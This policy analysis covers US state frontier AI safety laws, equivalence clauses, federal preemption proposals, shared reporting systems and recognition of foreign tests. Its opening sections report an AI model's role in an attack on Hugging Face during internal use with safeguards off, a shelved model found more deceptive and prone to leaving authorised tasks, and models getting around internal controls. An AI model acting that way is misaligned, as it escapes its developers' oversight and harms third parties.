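GPT-5.6 then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had released it to the public on 9 July, after government tests, and admitted its role 12 days later. The tests may have been careful, but they covered a product with its safeguards switched on, and the danger came from OpenAI running the model internally with some of them switched off. A developer could have excellent relations with reviewers and a well-protected product, and still run its own experiments badly.

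### What else made OpenAI more careful

On 28 September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

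No law is known to have required OpenAI to withhold the model. Several other pressures were present at the time:

- The July attack had compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, so an agent that ignored its limits was a danger to the company itself.
- Customers would be reluctant to give a deceptive agent access to their files and accounts.
- Bonta had announced his investigation in September, and any new incident would have strengthened his case.
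- SB 53 already made OpenAI's safety framework binding, so releasing a model in breach of it could have led to a penalty.

The state law's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is very small compared with the revenue from a new flagship model, so it is unlikely to have determined OpenAI's decision. The attack and the investigation are better explanations. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act as it did, because paying customers would notice the fault.

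That last point makes it hard to generalise from this case. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) distinguishes accidents that harm a company's customers from those that harm other people. Customers can go elsewhere, so market forces add to the pressure of liability when they are harmed, but add much less when the accident harms other people. Hugging Face suffered the second kind of accident, from a test that none of OpenAI's customers had bought or could have inspected.

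Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, adds that frontier developers are racing for market share, that safety research has high upfront costs, and that rivals can benefit from its results without paying for them. All three encourage a developer to spend too little on safety, even if its managers care about it. A rule that binds every developer can change these incentives in a way that another filing does not, because no company falls behind by obeying it. New York's original ban on deploying models with an unreasonable risk would have been such a rule. The governor signed the ban's removal into law a month after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own.

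After the July attack, OpenAI asked California for a stricter law. According to The Next Web, it wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls. OpenAI has an interest in this because it already pays for such controls, and a new law would make its rivals pay too. The rule would still address the kind of accident that current state laws missed.

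## Ways to remove duplication without lowering standards

Sending the same report to three states doesn't make a model safer, so lawmakers could stop requiring the extra copies without harming anyone. But most proposals to simplify AI law would also change what developers must do, and some would let them do less. As the worked example showed, a filing cost can push a developer out of a market without improving its model, so a good reform would remove duplicate filings without changing safety duties.

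### Equivalence clauses

California, New York and Illinois have written a partial solution into their own acts. An equivalence clause lets compliance with one regime count as compliance with another, and all three states have one for future federal rules. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) finds the same basic procedure in each:

1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's requirements, or stricter.
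2. A developer that wants to follow the federal standard instead declares this to the agency.
3. The state then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
4. If the developer breaches the federal standard, it violates state law.

The last step protects the safety floor well because a state's attorney general can still seek a penalty if federal officials fail to enforce their own standard. The clauses also cover guidance documents, so a developer could make voluntary federal guidance binding on itself by choosing to rely on it.

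In California and New York, the clause covers only incident reports. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) also requires a developer using a federal standard to send the state a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to the federal government. The California text, as republished by Counsel Stack, has no such requirement, so the state's emergency office might not hear of an incident unless federal officials passed the report on.

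The Illinois clause covers more but is harder to satisfy. The federal standard must match the state's rules on incident reporting, reducing catastrophic risk and independent audits. A developer that meets it is "deemed in compliance with this Act" as a whole, according to the Illinois General Assembly. Morrison Foerster reads this as covering safety frameworks and audits as well as incident reports. Read literally, the clause might also excuse a developer from registering each year or running a channel for whistleblowers, although the federal standard need not deal with either. The phrase "to the extent" may prevent that, because a developer can't meet a federal standard on whistleblowers if there isn't one.

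The clauses have had no effect so far, because no federal law requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. The federal review framework of August 2026 is unlikely to change that, since it is secret and has no known reporting duty.

Even with a suitable federal law, the savings could be small. From 2027 a developer must send four reports on any incident that all three states cover: one to California, one to New York and two to different offices in Illinois. If Congress then required a federal report within 72 hours, but no audits, and left the state acts in place, the developer would send five reports without equivalence clauses and still four with them: one to Washington, a copy to New York and two to Illinois. Illinois would still require both of its reports because a federal law without audits fails its equivalence test. If the federal law also required equivalent audits,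 the number would fall to two.

The clauses also don't reduce duplication among the states. New York can't accept a report filed with California in place of one filed under its own act, because its clause recognises only federal standards. The three legislatures could fix this by adding each other's acts to the list of regimes they recognise.

If a federal standard later became too weak, California and New York would have to revoke its designation, and developers would return to the state rules. Illinois has a vaguer requirement that its agency only issue "updated guidance documents". In all three states, protection would depend on officials noticing the change and being willing to act.

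### Attempts to override state law

Congress can remove duplication more thoroughly by preempting state law. Preemption is express if a federal statute specifies which state laws it overrides. It is implied if a court finds that a state law conflicts with federal law or obstructs its purpose. Morrison Foerster suggests that the equivalence clauses weaken the case for implied preemption, because a state law is harder to portray as an obstacle if the state accepts compliance with federal rules.

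President Trump tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order against what it called excessive state regulation. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, describe its main instructions:

- The attorney general must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
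- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days and restrict some broadband funding for states that have them.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models.
- The Federal Trade Commission must explain how its ban on deceptive practices applies to AI, and consider whether it overrides state laws that require changes to truthful answers.
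- White House advisers must draft a law to preempt state AI laws, but not those on child safety or on a state's own use of AI.

The order can't displace a state law by itself. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* explains that this would take further agency action or a court case, and advises companies to treat the California and New York requirements as fully in force. The order could even help the states if the FCC's part produced a reporting standard as strict as theirs, which California and New York could then designate under their equivalence clauses. But the FCC's authority to regulate AI models is doubtful.

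The three frontier acts have survived so far. Illinois passed its act seven months after the order. Wilson Sonsini thought a federal challenge to the Illinois act was far from certain because the White House's position on AI was changing. New York opened its registration website on 10 November 2026 and told large developers to register by 1 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

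Congress has considered several plans of its own, including a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". A safety group complained that the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

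Seven weeks later Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill's duties, which depend on a developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. Because it requires audits, a law like this might meet the Illinois conditions for equivalence. But its sponsors want uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

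Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has proposed a framework for frontier AI. Londono (2026) replied in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal framework can help consumers and industry only if it is a single statute that preempts state law.

None of these plans is law, and unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight could follow. Cantwell's framework may therefore matter more in 2027 than it did in 2026.

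### A federal minimum or a federal maximum

A federal law can set a minimum standard and let states require more, or it can bar them from going further. The federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, and many states require more. For medical devices that have been through the FDA's full approval process, however, states generally can't impose safety requirements that differ from the federal ones or add to them.

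A federal law can set the minimum and maximum requirements at the same level, which gives the whole country one standard. If Congress instead barred state rules without adding duties of its own, it would set a maximum and no minimum. Some Republicans tried and failed to pass a moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025.

One argument for a maximum is cost. The Center for Data Innovation's *New York’s AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argues that even similar state laws create friction and move the country further from a clear national approach. Several attorneys general can interpret the same sentence differently, so a company has to prepare for the strictest reading. A second argument is that developers generally sell one version of a model nationwide, so strict states also make decisions for people elsewhere who can't vote in their elections. The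 second argument seems stronger, because the duplicate filings are cheap.

A federal maximum can be strict. Congress could adopt New York's deadlines and Illinois's audits for the whole country, and nobody would lose any protection on the day the law took effect. The main risk is that the technology would later change and the maximum would prevent states from responding.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that because only California's legislature can change the act's definitions, only Congress could update them if it copied the act as a maximum federal standard. The group wants a federal agency to have the power to set and enforce minimum safety measures.

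The accident at Hugging Face shows how soon a gap in the law can appear. The attack came six weeks after Obernolte and Trahan released their draft, and California's law did not require OpenAI to report it. If a three-year bar had already been in force, no state could have widened its definition of a reportable incident until 2029, and the gap would have remained unless Congress closed it. The California lawsuit against OpenAI would probably have survived the bar, because it relies on laws that apply to every kind of business.

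States are still adding to their rules. According to *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026), a proposed second RAISE Act in New York would give regulators more power to examine how companies develop models. It could limit the computing available to developers, and it would require independent audits, for which the auditors but not the developers would need a state license. A federal minimum would leave room for experiments like this. If one worked, Congress could adopt it nationally. If it wasted money, the mistake would be in only one state's law, though most developers would still have to pay for it.

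A state or federal law can remove the competitive pressure to cut safety tests if it imposes real duties on developers. Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* argues this for state minimum standards, but a duty set by Congress would bind rivals just as well.

Some developers seem able to accept stricter rules than those of the least demanding state. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, including its audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But OpenAI may have hoped that the bill would become a model for Congress, so its endorsement doesn't show that it would welcome additional requirements from other states.

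### One reporting system for many states

States can also work together to reduce paperwork without waiting for Congress. Narayan proposes that New York share confidential frontier safety reports with other states through the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System (NMLS), a platform that state financial regulators launched in 2008 for mortgage lenders and opened to money transmitters in 2012.

A money transmitter uses the system in roughly this way:

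1. It enters details of its owners, managers and finances once and uploads its documents.
2. It selects the states where it wants a licence and pays each state's fee.
3. Each state reviews the application, asks for anything extra that its own law requires, and makes its own decision.
4. If the company later changes a director or an address, it updates one record, which all those states can see.

States share paperwork through the system, and each keeps its power to license. A crypto exchange still needs dozens of licences to cover the country, but it no longer has to start each application from scratch.

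A common record also made it easier for states to share the work of checking companies. In 2018 seven states agreed that one of them would examine an applicant's business plan, cybersecurity, managers and defences against money laundering, and that the others would accept the findings. More states joined later. Regulators also began to inspect the largest payment companies jointly. Joint inspections remove repeat visits but still involve several supervisors at once, whereas the rotation of bank examiners sometimes left a lenient examiner to inspect a bank alone.

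A common form would suit the AI acts because all three states ask for the same few facts about an incident. Each state leaves the reporting mechanism to its agency, so the agencies could probably agree on one website without new laws. The developer would fill in one form and select the states that should receive it. It would still have to meet the 72-hour deadline where that applies.

Sharing reports between states is legally harder than collecting them in one place. New York's office may pass incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks to "other governmental entities", and the reports stay exempt from its public records law. California and Illinois allow officials to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which probably means agencies of the same state. If so, New York could send its reports to California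 without getting California's in return.

Using the financial platform also raises a confidentiality problem. Federal law protects information in the NMLS when financial regulators share it with each other. New York's AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services, but California and Illinois send AI reports to their emergency agencies, which might need a separate agreement or a change in federal law to get the same protection. A single store of reports about dangerous models would also be an attractive target for hackers.

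If the states solved these problems, the system could improve safety as well as save time, without weakening any state's rules. An official in a state without a frontier act could learn about a pattern of accidents, and a small office could use another state's technical analysis. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), New York's office can consider requiring information about what happened after an incident, and that information would make the shared record more useful.

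### Accepting another country's tests

Governments can recognise different parts of each other's work. In the most limited form, a regulator accepts another's evidence but makes its own decision. EU and US medicines regulators, for example, spent several years assessing each other's inspectors and can now rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. Each side still decides for itself whether to approve a drug.

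Governments cooperate on testing frontier AI, but no known agreement between the EU, the UK and the United States obliges one to accept another's results. The British and American testing institutes signed a cooperation agreement in 2024 and jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI later that year. A developer can use such tests in its own safety assessment and describe them in its report to the EU's AI Office. The AI Office can still ask for more, because the AI Act gives the tests no special status.

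Recognition of foreign approvals has gone further for specialised products. Great Britain accepts many medical devices with an EU certificate, including devices that use AI, but the EU doesn't accept British approvals in return. For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act lets a testing body in another country do the work of a European notified body if the EU has an agreement with that country. This could save a maker of medical AI a second assessment. It wouldn't help a frontier developer with its general-purpose model, which doesn't need a certificate.

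One American proposal would have recognised EU rules directly. In February 2026 Senator Bill Cunningham introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a different bill from the one that became law. It would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and followed it. A developer with a similar protocol could instead have qualified by agreeing to be bound by the EU rules behind the Code of Practice, letting a federal agency test its models, or complying with another state's similar framework. The enacted law has no such recognition between states.

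The Illinois bill shows how recognition can lower standards even when the foreign rules are strict. A developer that followed the EU rules would have gained protection from negligence lawsuits, and would have lost a reason to do more than those rules require. The alternative, a federal testing agreement, was weaker still because the bill didn't require the model to pass any test. The bill also gave Illinois no way to withdraw recognition if the EU relaxed its rules.

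A safer form of recognition would cover one task at a time. For example, the AI Office could accept an American test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, if it could see the method and repeat part of the test. It would still need its own evidence on harmful manipulation, which the three state acts don't mention. This would save the developer and the regulator some expensive work without letting the weaker regime set the safety standard.

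| Device | Duplication removed | Is the safety floor kept? | Who can change the floor later? | If the recognised regime weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence clause in California or New York | Some incident filings | Yes | The state | The state must withdraw recognition |
| Equivalence clause in Illinois | Filings, and separate framework and audit duties | Yes, if the federal duties really match | The state | The agency must update its guidance |
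| Federal minimum | None, unless states recognise it | Yes | Congress; states can go higher | State rules still apply |
| Federal maximum | State filings and safety duties it covers | Only if it matches the strictest state | Congress, or an agency it empowers | Protection falls in every state |
| Shared reporting system | Repeated forms | Yes | Each state | Each state's own rules still apply |
| Recognition of foreign tests | Repeated tests | Yes, if the tests cover the same dangers | Each government | Depends on whether the agreement allows withdrawal |

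Lawmakers could combine several of these options. If Congress set a minimum that included audits, all three states could recognise it, and a shared website could automatically send New York its copy of each incident report. The developer would fill in one form. Illinois could still add a new safety duty later, which it could not do under a federal maximum. The states would also keep their supervisory powers, which national authorities would lose to ESMA under the European Commission's proposal for crypto firms.
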